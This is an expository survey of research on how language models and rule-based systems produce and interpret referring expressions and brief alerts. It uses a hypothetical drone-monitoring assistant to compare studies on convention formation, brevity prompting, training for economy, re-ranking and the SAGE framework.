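According to *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning* (Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke, 2026), researchers usually write a small vocabulary by hand. They may base it on theory or intuition, or choose whichever one makes the model's predictions look best. A hand-written vocabulary ties the model to the situations the researchers had in mind. Choosing a vocabulary for its fit is even riskier in safety work, because results on past tests used for tuning will overstate how good it is.

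Researchers can also ask people, in separate experiments, what they would say or what they think a message means. Tsvilodub and colleagues call this "expensive and cumbersome". Researchers have often used it to measure how likely people find different facts, but not widely to collect alternatives. (They can also have a language model propose the alternatives, which is Tsvilodub and colleagues' own approach.)

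For the drones, measuring how operators interpret messages can take many hours because the answers depend on what the operators expect. If 30 operators each judge what the 31 audible messages refer to, at ten seconds per judgement, the work takes less than three hours in total. Repeating it for each of the 24 readings an operator might be worried about takes 62 hours, and repeating it for every pair of those readings takes 713 hours. The listener equation saves most of this work by predicting the answers from the lexicon and the operator's expectations, and the designers can use a few of the saved hours to check whether the predictions hold.

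Pu and colleagues argue similarly for explicit reasoning. They point out that annotated data from users is expensive, and their system needed none. In a test, 48 people still communicated their patterns more efficiently to it than to a version that took clues literally.

Neural systems need manual work too. *An Eight-Layer Framework for Synthetic ATC Speech Generation* (2026) covers speech recognition at the Daytona Beach airport control tower. To adapt a recogniser to one airport, people who know aviation terms have to find usable transmissions in long recordings, cut them out, transcribe them and check the result. The study had 963 such transmissions and examined how much synthetic speech could be added without weakening what the recogniser learns from the real ones. If the airport renames a taxiway, an engineer can update a hand-written lexicon in minutes, but the recogniser may need new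 recordings of people saying the name.

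## How well do neural models communicate with human partners?

A language model can report a problem that nobody put in a lexicon, such as a drone tangled in fishing line, and its wording can sound natural. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) had people play a picture-description game with GPT-5. When GPT-5 was prompted to give short, humanlike descriptions, 59% of the players thought it was a person.

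Language models can also fill in what a speaker leaves out, without a listener equation or table of meanings. Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Contextual Inference Fails*, using written instructions for building with coloured blocks. An instruction might ask for three green blocks and then a yellow stack beside them, without giving its height. The natural guess is that the yellow stack should also be three blocks high.

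Pragmatic Pia, one of the two scripted speakers who gave the instructions, left out a number or colour only when the natural guess was right. With her, GPT-5.1 made that guess in 98% of cases, Claude Opus 4.5 in 92.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 88.8%, although they had no examples or guidance on how to fill the gaps.

Literal Lisa left out details just as often, but the natural guess was right for only four of her 12 incomplete instructions. The models saw the intended structure after every attempt, so they could have learned not to trust that guess. Claude still made the natural guess in 92.4% of cases, while GPT-5.1 dropped to 79% and Gemini to 70%. GPT-5.1's confidence also fell by 0.6 points on a four-point scale, while Claude's fell by only 0.1.

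### Knowing when to ask

Bila and colleagues then let the models ask questions. A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and a question cost 5. If the natural guess is right with probability p, guessing earns an average of

$$10p - 10(1-p) = 20p - 10$$

and asking first earns 5, provided the builder then gets the structure right. Asking therefore pays when p is below 0.75. A builder that has learned how the two speakers behave should never question Pia and should question Lisa about all 12 incomplete instructions.

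| Model | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Correct structures overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% |

GPT-5.1's confidence ratings had been the most sensitive to Lisa's unreliability, yet it never asked her anything. Gemini asked about almost everything and so lost about 59 of the 200 points available with Pia. Bila and colleagues used only four lists of instructions in this version, so the exact counts are not very reliable, but none of the models treated the two speakers very differently. People did somewhat better in an earlier experiment. The half who asked any questions did so on 37% of Lisa's trials and 28% of Pia's, even though nobody answered.

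GPT-5.1 went wrong because its uncertainty didn't affect its actions. An engineer could fix that with the inequality above, if the model's confidence were accurate enough to use for p.

In this game the model is the listener, whereas an AI teammate that sends alerts is mainly a speaker. Skill in one role doesn't guarantee skill in the other. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (Sieker and Zarrieß, 2026) compared the two roles in 14 language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one task, a model chose between words such as "the" and "a" to complete a German sentence, and separately judged whether a completed sentence was appropriate. Many models were better at judging sentences than at completing them, and a correct judgement on an item didn't reliably predict a correct completion. These tasks differ greatly from warning someone about a rotor, but the results are a reason not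 to infer that a model will write good alerts because it interprets instructions well.

### One object among several

In *Vision-Language Models Are Not Pragmatically Competent in Referring Expression Generation*, Ma, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested eight vision-language models (language models that also take images) as speakers. They marked one object in each of 1,485 photographs and asked the models to describe it so that someone else could pick it out. People then saw the photograph without the mark and clicked on the object they thought the description meant.

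GPT-4o did best of the eight models. People found the right object from 59.8% of its descriptions, compared with 92.2% of spoken descriptions by other people. GPT-4o struggled mostly with photographs that contained several objects of the same kind, where its success rate was 48.1%, compared with 83.3% when there was only one. Its most common failure was a description that fitted more than one object.

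GPT-4o also used far too many words. Even when its descriptions identified the object, about 90% of the words did not help listeners find it, compared with under 10% for people. Prompting the model to be brief reduced the share of unhelpful words to 53%, but the success rate also fell, to 51.7%, because the model cut some words that listeners needed. People often just say where the object is ("on the left"), while the models tended to list colours and shapes.

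GPT-4o dates from 2024. A drone assistant also has an advantage that these models lacked. Drones are numbered, so an assistant that reads battery levels from a data feed can say "drone 3" without describing the drone. The weakness matters more when the assistant has to describe something in a camera image, such as one swimmer among several.

### Agreeing on a name

People who keep referring to the same thing soon settle on a short name for it, and psychologists call this temporary agreement a conceptual pact. Two people in one experiment ended up calling a basket the "scary rodent". A drone crew might similarly settle on a short name for a half-collapsed barn it flies over all afternoon.

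That basket comes from *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, January 2026). In the study, a director describes 12 baskets in order, and a matcher tries to put them in the same order. Each pair played four rounds by text chat. The 32 human pairs improved from 80% accuracy to over 90% while using fewer words each round.

When GPT-5.2 directed a person, accuracy started at about 85% and fell by an average of 15 points per round, which implies roughly 40% by the fourth. GPT-5.2 sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order, and it kept adding new details to its descriptions. Some people tried asking questions and gave up. When a person directed GPT-5.2, accuracy started lower than for any other kind of pair and didn't improve, and the conversations were the longest.

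Two design choices may have lowered GPT-5.2's scores. Zeng and colleagues turned off its reasoning so that it would reply quickly. They also didn't show it the pictures from earlier rounds again, because human players couldn't see them either. But a person can remember what the "scary rodent" looked like, whereas GPT-5.2 had only the words. When two copies of GPT-5.2 played together with reasoning on, they scored 92% to 100% in the last round, compared with 77% with it off. The researchers ran each of these extra settings only once or twice, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

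In February, Jones and colleagues reported more encouraging results for pairs of models, but not for models paired with people. Players took turns describing ten tangrams, which are abstract figures made of simple shapes. Over five rounds of the ten figures, human pairs improved from 81% to 93% accuracy and shortened their descriptions from 20 words to six. Pairs of GPT-5 copies improved from 56% to 99%, but their descriptions hardly shortened, from 58 words to 56. Mixed pairs of a person and a model improved from 54% to only about 70%, and still used about 30 words per description at the end.

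In the mixed pairs, people mostly described the figures by likeness, such as "the ice skater", while GPT-5, left to itself, tended to describe triangles and angles. GPT-5 was no more likely to reuse a description that had worked with a human partner than one that had failed. Five other models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5-mini, have done worse than GPT-5 even when paired with each other. According to *TRACE* (2026), they didn't develop conventions on a set of tangrams where human pairs improved from 78% to 96%.

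Matching vocabulary can make two models look more coordinated than they are. In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, a June study of another tangram game, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) compared real pairs with artificial ones, made by combining rounds in which members of different pairs had described the same figure. If partners develop their own names for things, real pairs should share more words than artificial ones. Among humans, the odds of a turn containing shared vocabulary were about seven times as high in real pairs as in artificial ones. Among GPT-5 copies, 98% of turns contained shared vocabulary in both real and artificial pairs.

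Copies of the same model probably agree because they start with the same tendencies and because their turns were about eight times as long as people's, which makes some overlap almost inevitable. Their agreement is poor evidence of cooperation, but it could help operators, who may understand a new copy straight away if they have learned how another copy describes things.

The GPT-5 pairs in this study succeeded in 95% of rounds, but they failed more often as the game went on, even though Wang and colleagues had set reasoning to high. So reasoning may not fully fix the decline in the basket game. These pairs had little chance to develop short names, since each figure appeared fewer than two times on average.

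### Telling a model to be brief

The January and February studies seemed to contradict each other. Both paired identical models, but in January accuracy fell and descriptions stayed long, while in February accuracy rose, and descriptions also shortened once the prompt required it. To find out why, members of the two teams ran 40 sessions of the basket game with pairs of GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.5 (Zeng, Paige and colleagues, 2026, *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication*). Half of the sessions used a general instruction to be informative but concise. The other half used a much firmer prompt, with instructions for the director to make its descriptions "AS SHORT AS POSSIBLE" and to use only a word or two in later rounds.

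With the general instruction, GPT-5.2 pairs used an average of 1,251 words per round and GPT-5.5 pairs used 710. The firmer prompt cut these averages by 63% and 76%, to about 465 and 173. By the fifth round, GPT-5.5 used fewer than three words per basket and repeated the same words every time. Its accuracy in that round was 97.5%, compared with 92.5% for GPT-5.2. Across ten sessions of 12 baskets each, that is three misplaced baskets for GPT-5.5 and nine for GPT-5.2, so the difference could be partly luck.

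The firmness of the prompt therefore explains much of the disagreement about length. It doesn't explain the fall in accuracy in January, because accuracy was high with both prompts in June. One likely reason for the difference is that the new study gave the models the pictures from earlier rounds. Every session included these pictures, so nobody can tell how much they helped. Besides their demands for brevity, the two prompts also differed in other ways, including the output format and the rules for interaction.

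No people took part in the June sessions, and two copies of a model may accept a shorthand that a person would find unclear. The February team had already tried a similar prompt on GPT-5 with human partners. Jones and colleagues found that these pairs' messages became as short as those between people. Accuracy improved a little over the standard prompt but stayed well below that of human pairs. A prompt can therefore shorten a model's messages, but people may still not understand them.

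### Training for economy

A developer can reward brevity in training instead of asking for it in a prompt. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) started with Gemma-3-12B, a fairly small model with downloadable weights. They had it produce four descriptions of an image, checked which ones a simulated listener understood, and trained it to prefer the shortest of those. The training games involved no people.

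Human listeners then played with the trained model. Over repeated references to the same photographs, its messages became 41% shorter and its success rate rose by about 15%. With tangrams, its messages became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. People also responded faster to this model than to a version trained only for success, which was more accurate but used much longer messages. A version trained only for brevity produced short messages that often failed. The drone planner's designers also had to balance success against brevity, and they couldn't find a sensible penalty for long messages. Vaduguru and colleagues avoided setting a penalty by comparing lengths only among messages that succeeded.

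Wright and Suhr (2026), in *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, rewarded individual words according to where a listener would look on hearing them. They trained one copy of Molmo-7B, another small model, on about 17,000 recordings of people's eye movements so that it could predict this. A second copy then learned to write descriptions. In one version, its reward for each word was

$$r_t = \frac{d_{t-1} - d_t}{d_0}$$

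where d is the distance from the listener's predicted gaze to the object after each word, and d₀ is the distance at the start. If "man" brings the gaze from 10 cm away to 6 cm, it earns 0.4. If "pink" then brings it onto the object, that word earns the other 0.6. A word that doesn't move the gaze any closer earns nothing.

Wright and Suhr tested the results on people who heard the descriptions through a speech synthesiser, much as an operator hears an alert.

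| Source of descriptions | Success with people | Words | Seconds to find the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Molmo-7B | 75.2% | 15.4 | 8.2 |
| Rewarded for bringing the gaze closer | 75.5% | 4.0 | 5.1 |
| Rewarded if the gaze reached the object at any point | 80.0% | 9.5 | 7.0 |
| Rewarded only for success, no gaze | 86.0% | 18.1 | 8.8 |
| People | 92.5% | 3.4 | 3.9 |

Wright and Suhr report in their abstract that descriptions shortened to 4.0 words and success rose to 80.0%, but these figures come from different versions of the model. The shortest gaze-trained descriptions succeeded no more often than the original ones, though they saved listeners three seconds, which is a lot in an alert. In a check of 50 examples, gaze training removed redundant words but also made more descriptions ambiguous.

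The four-word version saves an average of 3.7 seconds compared with the version that learned from success alone, but it fails 10.5 percentage points more often. Which is better depends on how much harm a misunderstanding does. On those averages, the longer descriptions are better if each failure causes a delay of more than about 35 seconds. A pilot who has lost sight of the right swimmer could easily lose that much time.

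### Partners who know different things

In most of these games, both partners can see the same objects, and only the target is secret. But an assistant and an operator may each know things that the other doesn't. *Flout at Your Own Risk* (VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy, July 2026) tested teams of models in this situation. Three directors each saw one side of a finished Lego structure, and a builder had to construct it from their instructions in 20 turns. Some games began with part of the structure already in place.

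A single builder that could see all three sides finished over 92% of the structure, a gain of more than 60 points from the starting position. When three directors and a builder could all see everything, the gain was only 10 to 16 points. When each director saw only its own side, the gain fell to 5.8 points with GPT-4.1-mini as directors and 7.9 with GPT-5.4-mini. Communication explains only part of the gap between the single builder and the teams, because the single builder also received a list of three correct moves at every turn.

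Prompting the builder to consider each message's truthfulness, relevance and clarity raised the gain with GPT-4.1-mini directors to 8.7 points, which was borderline significant. The same prompt made no reliable difference with GPT-5.4-mini directors, perhaps because their messages were already easier to interpret. A tool that worked out the effect of each instruction before the builder acted made a larger difference. Without it, the gains under the standard prompt were only 1.4 and 5.4 points.

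VanderHoeven and colleagues also used Grice's maxims to compare the directors' mistakes. False information did the most damage, followed in order by irrelevant instructions, messages of the wrong length, and ambiguous messages. A stronger builder could handle overly long messages. Longer messages from Qwen3.5-9B directors were associated with more failed moves when the builder was GPT-4.1-mini, but not reliably when it was GPT-5.4-mini. No builder could make much use of an instruction about a side that was already complete.

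This ranking may not carry over to alerts, since these builders had a fixed number of turns but no clock. The study's definition of a fully usable message also ignores time. It requires

$$\frac{|U \cap D|}{|U \cup (D \setminus W)|} = 1$$

where U is the set of facts in the message, D is what the speaker knows and W is what everyone can already see. A director who knows three missing facts and mentions one scores a third. An assistant that tried to score 1 would have to announce every fault in a single message, and the operator would still be listening to it when the second drone went down.

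### With seconds to spare

Length is the most obvious problem for a spoken alert. At 150 words a minute, GPT-5's typical 58-word tangram description would take 23 seconds to say, while each scene in the drone experiment by Das and colleagues lasted about 17 seconds. Length is also the easiest problem to fix, with a firm prompt or some training, as long as somebody checks that the shortened description still identifies only one thing.

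Naming the wrong drone is much more dangerous, and shortening the message doesn't prevent it. GPT-5.2 tended to make this kind of mistake, describing baskets out of order, when reasoning was turned off. A designer might also turn reasoning off in a model that has to warn someone within a second or two. None of these studies measured how much reasoning a model can do before its warning comes too late.

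A model's failure to form conceptual pacts, or shared names for things, probably matters less for alerts than for the conversation between them. The crew and the assistant have no shared history of discussing an unexpected fault, and crews can learn standard names for batteries and rotors in training. Between alerts, the crew might say "the barn" and the assistant might answer with a paragraph about "a partially collapsed agricultural building" instead of using the crew's shorter name.

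Operators may also be less willing to infer what a message leaves unsaid when it comes from a language model. Das and colleagues cite a study in which people interpreted the same ambiguous message less pragmatically when told it came from ChatGPT instead of a person. Participants in their own experiment understood the planner's short alerts well, so this reluctance isn't inevitable, at least after a briefing.

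There is little evidence on how much a model's alerts would vary from one occasion to the next. In January's extra basket games, a simpler prompt hardly changed GPT-5.2's final accuracy (75% compared with 77%). Changing the partner mattered far more. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 got only 8% of the baskets right in the last round when GPT-5.2 directed, but 63% when Claude did. The researchers played each combination at most twice, so these figures mainly show how unstable the results can be. A more useful test for an operator would be to give a model the same failing battery a hundred times and count the different ways it reports the failure.

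Stronger models have come out since GPT-5.2, the newest model that any of these studies paired with people, and they may do better. Given the same general instruction to be concise, GPT-5.5 used 43% fewer words than GPT-5.2. None of the studies had a language model warn people about problems that were getting worse while it spoke, so nobody knows how even the older models would compare with the planner or the fixed alarm.

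## Can a language model propose the words while explicit rules choose?

Das and colleagues' planner can predict how an operator will interpret a message, but only if somebody has put that message in the lexicon. A language model can word a message about anything, but it may describe the wrong object or take 58 words to do it. Several research groups have therefore split the job, so that a neural model supplies wording and explicit rules decide what to send. (Other hybrids use a language model to interpret what the operator says.)

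### Write many, keep one

*Reasoning about Pragmatics with Neural Listeners and Speakers* (Andreas and Klein, 2016) describes an early hybrid built for a simple game. Two players see the same two clip-art scenes, and one describes a scene so that the other can pick it out. In one pair, "the owl is wearing a hat" is accurate, but only "the owl is sitting in the tree" tells the scenes apart.

Andreas and Klein trained two networks on ordinary captions, which people had written for single scenes with no game in mind. One network writes captions. The other takes a caption and two scenes, and estimates which scene the caption describes. To produce a message, the system draws many captions of the target scene from the first network, scores each of them, and keeps the best. The score is

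$$S(d \mid r)^{\lambda} \cdot L(r \mid d)^{1-\lambda}$$

where d is the caption, r the target scene, S the probability that the first network would write that caption, and L the probability that the second network would pick the right scene. The weight λ lies between 0 and 1.

Although the aim is to be understood, using L alone is risky because a trained listener is imperfect. Andreas and Klein warn that a search for the captions it scores highest could turn up strings of words that mean nothing to a person. Including S keeps the captions close to what people write.

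People picked the right scene for 81% of the descriptions, compared with 69% for an earlier learned system and 50% for guessing. In a separate test, drawing more captions improved accuracy with diminishing returns, from 66% with one caption to 75% with ten, 83% with a hundred and 85% with a thousand.

This system has no lexicon, but its designers still had to set λ and the number of captions, and to specify what a message could refer to, which was easy with two scenes. Reuben Cohn-Gordon and colleagues later used similar reasoning to generate image captions one character at a time (2018) and for machine translation (2019).

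*On the Same Wavelength?* (Qiu et al., 2025) applied re-ranking to language models. In the game Wavelength, the speaker sees a number on a scale, such as hot (0) to cold (100), and gives a short clue to help the listener guess it. For 70, one person wrote "early winter", and listeners guessed 76 on average. In the hybrid system, a language model writes 32 clues, and the system then picks among them, favouring clues that the model was likely to write and that would lead a simulated listener to the right number.

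The table shows how far guesses were from the right number when Qwen3 32B, an open-weight model, wrote the clues.

| Who guesses | Model's clue | Model's clue, re-ranked | Clue after step-by-step reasoning | Reasoning, re-ranked | Clue by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 14.39 | 7.66 | 12.25 | 6.79 | 9.85 |
| Llama 3 70B | 15.18 | 9.87 | 12.74 | 8.62 | 8.54 |
| People | 15.48 | 11.92 | 14.23 | 11.61 | 8.98 |

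Re-ranking helped with every listener, including people, which is good evidence for the method, but how much it helped depended on who was guessing. When Qwen guessed, re-ranking cut the error of the plain clues by 47% and made them better than human clues. When people guessed, it cut the error by 23%, and human clues were still better. The simulated listener that ranked the clues was also Qwen, so the system was partly fitted to Qwen. A company that tested its alerts only on the model that ranks them could likewise overestimate how much the ranking helps people.

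The human clues also had an advantage because real listeners had, in effect, re-ranked them. The researchers had collected several clues for each number, tried them on other people and kept the best.

When the models acted as listeners, their guesses clustered more tightly than people's did. That could cause trouble in the drone planner, where an engineer would want to multiply the model's interpretation of a phrase by the operator's expectations. Suppose nobody has listed "losing power", and the language model gives each of the two batteries a probability of 0.45 and the wind 0.10. The prepared operator, with priors of 0.8 for drone 4's battery and 0.1 for each of the other two facts, then gives drone 4's battery 0.87, which is sensible. If the model instead puts 0.98 on drone 3's battery and 0.01 on each of the others, the result for drone 4's battery falls to 0.07, because the model's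 misplaced certainty outweighs the operator's priors.

### When the operator answers

Re-ranking as described so far handles one message at a time. Estienne, Ben Zenou and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Rational Speech Act*, extend RSA to conversations in which each partner knows something the other doesn't and both want the same answer. At each turn, their method adjusts the speaker and listener in alternation to raise

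$$G = H(U \mid M_S, W) + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}\big[\log L(y \mid u, m_L, w) - C(u)\big]$$

u is the message, w the conversation so far, m_S and m_L what the speaker and listener privately know, y the answer they want, and C the cost of the message. Capital letters stand for the same quantities before anyone knows their values. H is larger when the speaker spreads its choices over more messages. The second term is larger when the listener can work out the answer from a low-cost message, and α sets the weight of that term.

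The most useful addition for an AI teammate is a running estimate of what the partner knows:

$$B(m) = \prod_{i} S_i(u_i \mid w_i, m)$$

For each possible state of knowledge m, the method multiplies the probabilities that a partner who knew m would have said each thing this partner said. Suppose the drone planner could use this method and estimates an 84% probability that the operator has understood "Battery" as drone 4's battery. The operator then replies "checking drone 3". If an operator who had understood would say that 5% of the time, and one who hadn't would say it 90% of the time, the planner's estimate should fall to 23%, and it should send the full sentence.

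Estienne and colleagues tested the method on a game with six cards, each marked with a letter (A or B) and a number (1 or 2). One agent sees only the letters and the other only the numbers, and they take turns naming positions to find the card marked A1. Over 500 rounds, the agents found the card more often with this method than with versions of RSA that ignored the conversation.

In one printed round, A1 is in position 5, and the agents say 1, 5, 5, 5, 2 and 5. The 2 appears because the agents choose messages at random in proportion to their probability, which Estienne and colleagues say can be viewed as exploration. An operator who had just agreed with the assistant that the problem was on drone 5 would not welcome a mention of drone 2, so an assistant should send the most probable message instead.

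The second test used 1,878 template-based conversations in which a doctor tries to diagnose a patient. A very small language model, Llama 3.2 1B, supplied the literal speaker.

| Method | Perplexity (lower means the method found the real conversation less surprising) | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with no pragmatic reasoning | 60.835 | 7.9% |
| Classic RSA | 15.395 | 8.5% |
| Collaborative RSA | 15.362 | 8.5% |

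Classic RSA accounts for almost all of the improvement, and its share is only about 11 extra correct diagnoses. Estienne and colleagues think the doctor's estimate of what the patient knows stayed so vague that the two methods became nearly identical. The card game supports tracking a partner's knowledge, but the medical test doesn't show that this tracking helps in ordinary language.

The language model in this test only rates messages that the researchers listed in advance, so it doesn't propose any wording either. The researchers also had to define what each partner might know, the possible answers, and how often these occur together. The computation grows with the number of knowledge states multiplied by the numbers of answers and messages. Six cards give 64 × 64 states of private knowledge, seven answers and six messages, or about 172,000 combinations. If the assistant and the operator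 could each have any pattern of trouble in mind across 24 readings, there would be about 280 trillion pairs of states before counting messages. Das and colleagues avoid this by tracking each reading separately, and a conversational version would need a similar shortcut.

### An old algorithm with new parts

SAGE, a framework by Tsvilodub and colleagues, uses language models to judge candidate messages or interpretations as well as to write them. Its proposers are prompts for writing candidates, its evaluators are prompts for judging them, and its selectors are ordinary code that applies fixed rules to the judgements.

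SAGE's first test adapts the Incremental Algorithm from Dale and Reiter (1994), *Computational Interpretations of the Gricean Maxims in the Generation of Referring Expressions*. The algorithm describes one object so that a listener can tell it from the others nearby. It goes through a list of attributes in a fixed order, keeps only those that rule out at least one remaining alternative, and stops when no alternatives are left.

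Suppose the target is a small black dog, next to a large white dog and a small black cat, and the order is type, colour, size. "Dog" rules out the cat and "black" rules out the other dog, so the algorithm stops at "the black dog". It never goes back to remove a word that later words have made unnecessary. Dale and Reiter accept this because people also use redundant words, and because finding the shortest description is NP-hard, meaning that no known method can always do it quickly when there are many attributes. (With six attributes there are only 63 combinations, so a drone assistant could check them all.)

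Engineers have to write the order of the attributes, the everyday name for each thing ("dog" instead of "chihuahua"), and a function that records what the listener knows or can easily see. Dale and Reiter learned why the listener's knowledge matters from a transcript of two people assembling garden furniture. The printed instructions mentioned a "lag screw", and one person had to explain to the other that this was the long screw.

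SAGE replaces most of that with a language model, in this case GPT-3.5 from the summer of 2023:

1. The proposer writes four or eight descriptions of the target, each mentioning one detail.
2. The evaluator judges whether each description is true of the target and of every other object.
3. The selector calculates the share of other objects for which each description is false. If any description reaches 100%, it picks one of those at random and stops.
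4. Otherwise, the proposer adds a detail to the best descriptions and the process repeats, for up to five rounds.

Nobody has to rank the attributes or write down which words fit which objects, but the researchers still wrote the prompts, the stopping rule and the text describing each object.

The researchers tested the loop on coloured shapes in simple rooms, with one, four or eight other objects that differed from the target in at most two features. One of them checked the results by hand. With four or eight other objects, the loop's descriptions ruled out more of them than descriptions from a single GPT-3.5 call with a worked example. With one other object, there was no reliable difference. A version that wrote ten descriptions and chose the best, without adding details, did worse than the single call. So having rules choose from a list wasn't enough, and the gain came from adding details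 to the descriptions.

### One alert, sixteen judgements

Suppose four drones are fighting a fire near a river. Drone 3 is hovering over the water with fishing line around a rotor. Drone 2, on its way back to base, is trailing some harmless line from its landing gear. Drone 1 is also hovering over the river, and drone 4 is parked. The operator needs to hear about drone 3, and the proposer has written four candidates. (In practice the assistant could add "drone 3", but leaving out the number shows how the procedure works.)

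| Candidate | True of drone 1? | Drone 2? | Drone 3? | Drone 4? | Other drones ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Caught in fishing line" | no | yes | yes | no | 2 of 3 |
| "Hovering over the river" | yes | no | yes | no | 2 of 3 |
| "Line around a rotor" | no | no | yes | no | 3 of 3 |
| "Rotor on fire" | no | no | no | no | 3 of 3 |

"Rotor on fire" gets a perfect score because it fits no drone, so a check that the message is true of drone 3 has to remove it. If the judgements are correct, the selector is left with the right message, "Line around a rotor".

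Suppose the evaluator misjudges one cell and decides that "Caught in fishing line" is false of drone 2, perhaps because the description of drone 2 mentions "nylon" instead. That message now also rules out all three alternatives, so the selector picks between the two messages at random. Even though the selector follows its rule correctly, half the time the operator hears "Caught in fishing line", looks at drone 2, sees a harmless strand and goes back to the fire.

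The opposite mistake wastes time. If the evaluator wrongly marks "Line around a rotor" as also true of drone 2, the selector finds no perfect candidate and sends the message back for another detail. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that, with four other objects, descriptions were often good enough after one round, but the loop kept adding to them because the evaluator had misjudged them.

The evaluator's most dangerous mistake would be to judge "Rotor on fire" true of drone 3. Proposers sometimes invent details. In late rounds of the test, one description of a plain pink wall gained "a small dent near the bottom". The evaluator is supposed to catch such inventions, so the system's protection against false alarms depends on how accurately the evaluator judges whether a message is true.

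In separate checks on 51 pairs of sentences, that judgement was right 82% of the time. At that rate, if errors were independent, all four judgements about one message would be right only 45% of the time. Getting all four right 99% of the time would require about 99.75% accuracy on each. The error rate on simple facts, such as whether a drone has line on it, is probably much lower than 18%. Most of the 51 pairs came from general tests of logical inference, which are harder, and the loop's final descriptions were mostly good.

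### Good at suggesting, worse at judging

Across three studies, Tsvilodub and colleagues found that language models were reliable proposers but much less reliable evaluators. People rated the models' suggestions about as highly as suitable ones written by hand, and small changes to the prompt made little difference. The evaluators were sensitive to the wording of their prompts and struggled with formal questions, such as whether one sentence follows from another. When the researchers asked a GPT-3.5 evaluator which of Grice's maxims a remark violated, it flagged nearly every maxim. It had little trouble with everyday judgements, such as which of two situations is more typical.

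This does not necessarily conflict with Sieker and Zarrieß's finding that many models judge sentences better than they complete them. Their models judged whether a sentence was appropriate, which is closer to an everyday judgement than to logic. Proposing is also easier than having to answer once, because a model can write three poor suggestions and still succeed if the fourth is good, whereas a single wrong judgement can spoil the choice.

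The second of the three studies shows both a benefit and a drawback of explicit rules. "Black Bart killed the sheriff" suggests an ordinary killing, while "Black Bart caused the sheriff to die" suggests an unusual one, because the speaker didn't use the simpler wording. SAGE's program takes an utterance and two possible meanings, one typical and one unusual. A proposer writes three natural ways to express each meaning, and an evaluator checks whether any of them is simpler than the original utterance. The selector rules out any meaning that could have been expressed more simply, then picks the most likely one left.

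On 15 short stories, again with GPT-3.5, the program was right about 80% of the time for both odd and ordinary phrasings. The bare model was almost always wrong on the odd phrasings and almost always right on the ordinary ones. If the bare model's scores are close to 0% and 100%, the program is more accurate overall only when more than a fifth of utterances have odd phrasing. Odd phrasing is probably rarer than that in most conversation.

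The same inference could cause problems for an assistant that varies its wording freely. An operator who usually hears "drone 3 stopped" and one day hears "drone 3 has come to be stationary" may wonder what is different this time, even though the language model has only produced a new paraphrase.

Newer models should make far fewer errors of judgement than GPT-3.5, but they may also need explicit steps less. In the third study, which covered a wider range of implied meanings, breaking the task into steps improved the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and a small Llama model but not that of GPT-4o. The best reason to keep explicit steps with a strong model may be that engineers can inspect them.

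*Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (Liu, Arumugam and colleagues, 2026) makes that argument for systems built from several language models. It recommends borrowing the division of labour from established theories such as RSA instead of finding one by trial and error, partly because people can then follow what each component does. One example is an earlier system that drafts several ways to word a message, simulates how different audiences would react to each, and recommends the best.

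I think they are right about finding faults. In the fishing-line example, an engineer could use a log of the sixteen judgements to go straight to the cell that was wrong. Repairing the fault is harder than editing a lexicon, because the engineer would have to reword a prompt, and the new prompt could change judgements about messages that used to work.

### Let the rules pick the facts

It seems safer to have a rule-based system decide what is true and worth saying, and to use the language model only to put it into readable English. *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built for a robot that helps a person inspect trays of computer drives.

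The system compares different runs of the job. It records how long each run took, how many inspections it involved and how often the robot was unsure. It stores these facts in an ontology, a formal list of the kinds of thing in a domain and how they relate. It then applies hand-written rules to draw conclusions, for example that a run in which the robot was unsure more often was "more expensive". An existing algorithm gathers the facts about two runs into a stiff but accurate text. gpt-oss:20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, is then prompted to make this text shorter and simpler while keeping its meaning.

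For one pair of runs, the original text gave every number in its own clause, with phrases such as "'Plan X makespan' has value '28.20'". The model rewrote this as a few sentences that kept all the numbers and began by saying that plan X is cheaper, faster, shorter and better than plan Y.

The researchers compared 18 runs in pairs, which gave 153 comparisons, each at three levels of detail. At the most detailed level, the average text shrank from 1,789 words to 132. At 150 words a minute, reading it aloud would take less than one minute instead of 12. The model failed badly once, turning a 4,876-word text into 941 words of bullet points that were even harder to read than the original.

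To check whether the meaning had survived, Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues counted the words in each text, excluding common ones such as "and" and "the". They compared the counts using cosine similarity, which is 0 when two texts share no words and 1 when they use the same words in the same proportions. The averages were 0.71, 0.87 and 0.79 from the least to the most detailed level, and the researchers took this as evidence that the explanations were faithful.

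Word counts are a poor test of that because they ignore which words belong together. For example, the rules might produce "Drone 3 battery level is low. Drone 4 battery level is normal." The table shows scores for four rewrites of this message, counting the numbers as words and leaving out "is".

| Rewrite | Correct? | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| "Drone 4 battery level is low. Drone 3 battery level is normal." | no | 1.00 |
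| "Drone 3 battery low." | yes | 0.75 |
| "Drone 4 battery low." | no | 0.75 |
| "Drone 3 is running out of charge." | yes | below 0.75 |

The measure gives a perfect score to an alert that swaps the two drones and the worst score to a correct alert in new words. A program that extracted the drone number and the fault from each sentence and compared them with the source would catch the swap. The study shows that this measure would have missed such mistakes, not that gpt-oss:20b made them. No users took part, so it is unknown whether people would understand the explanations better or draw the right conclusions.

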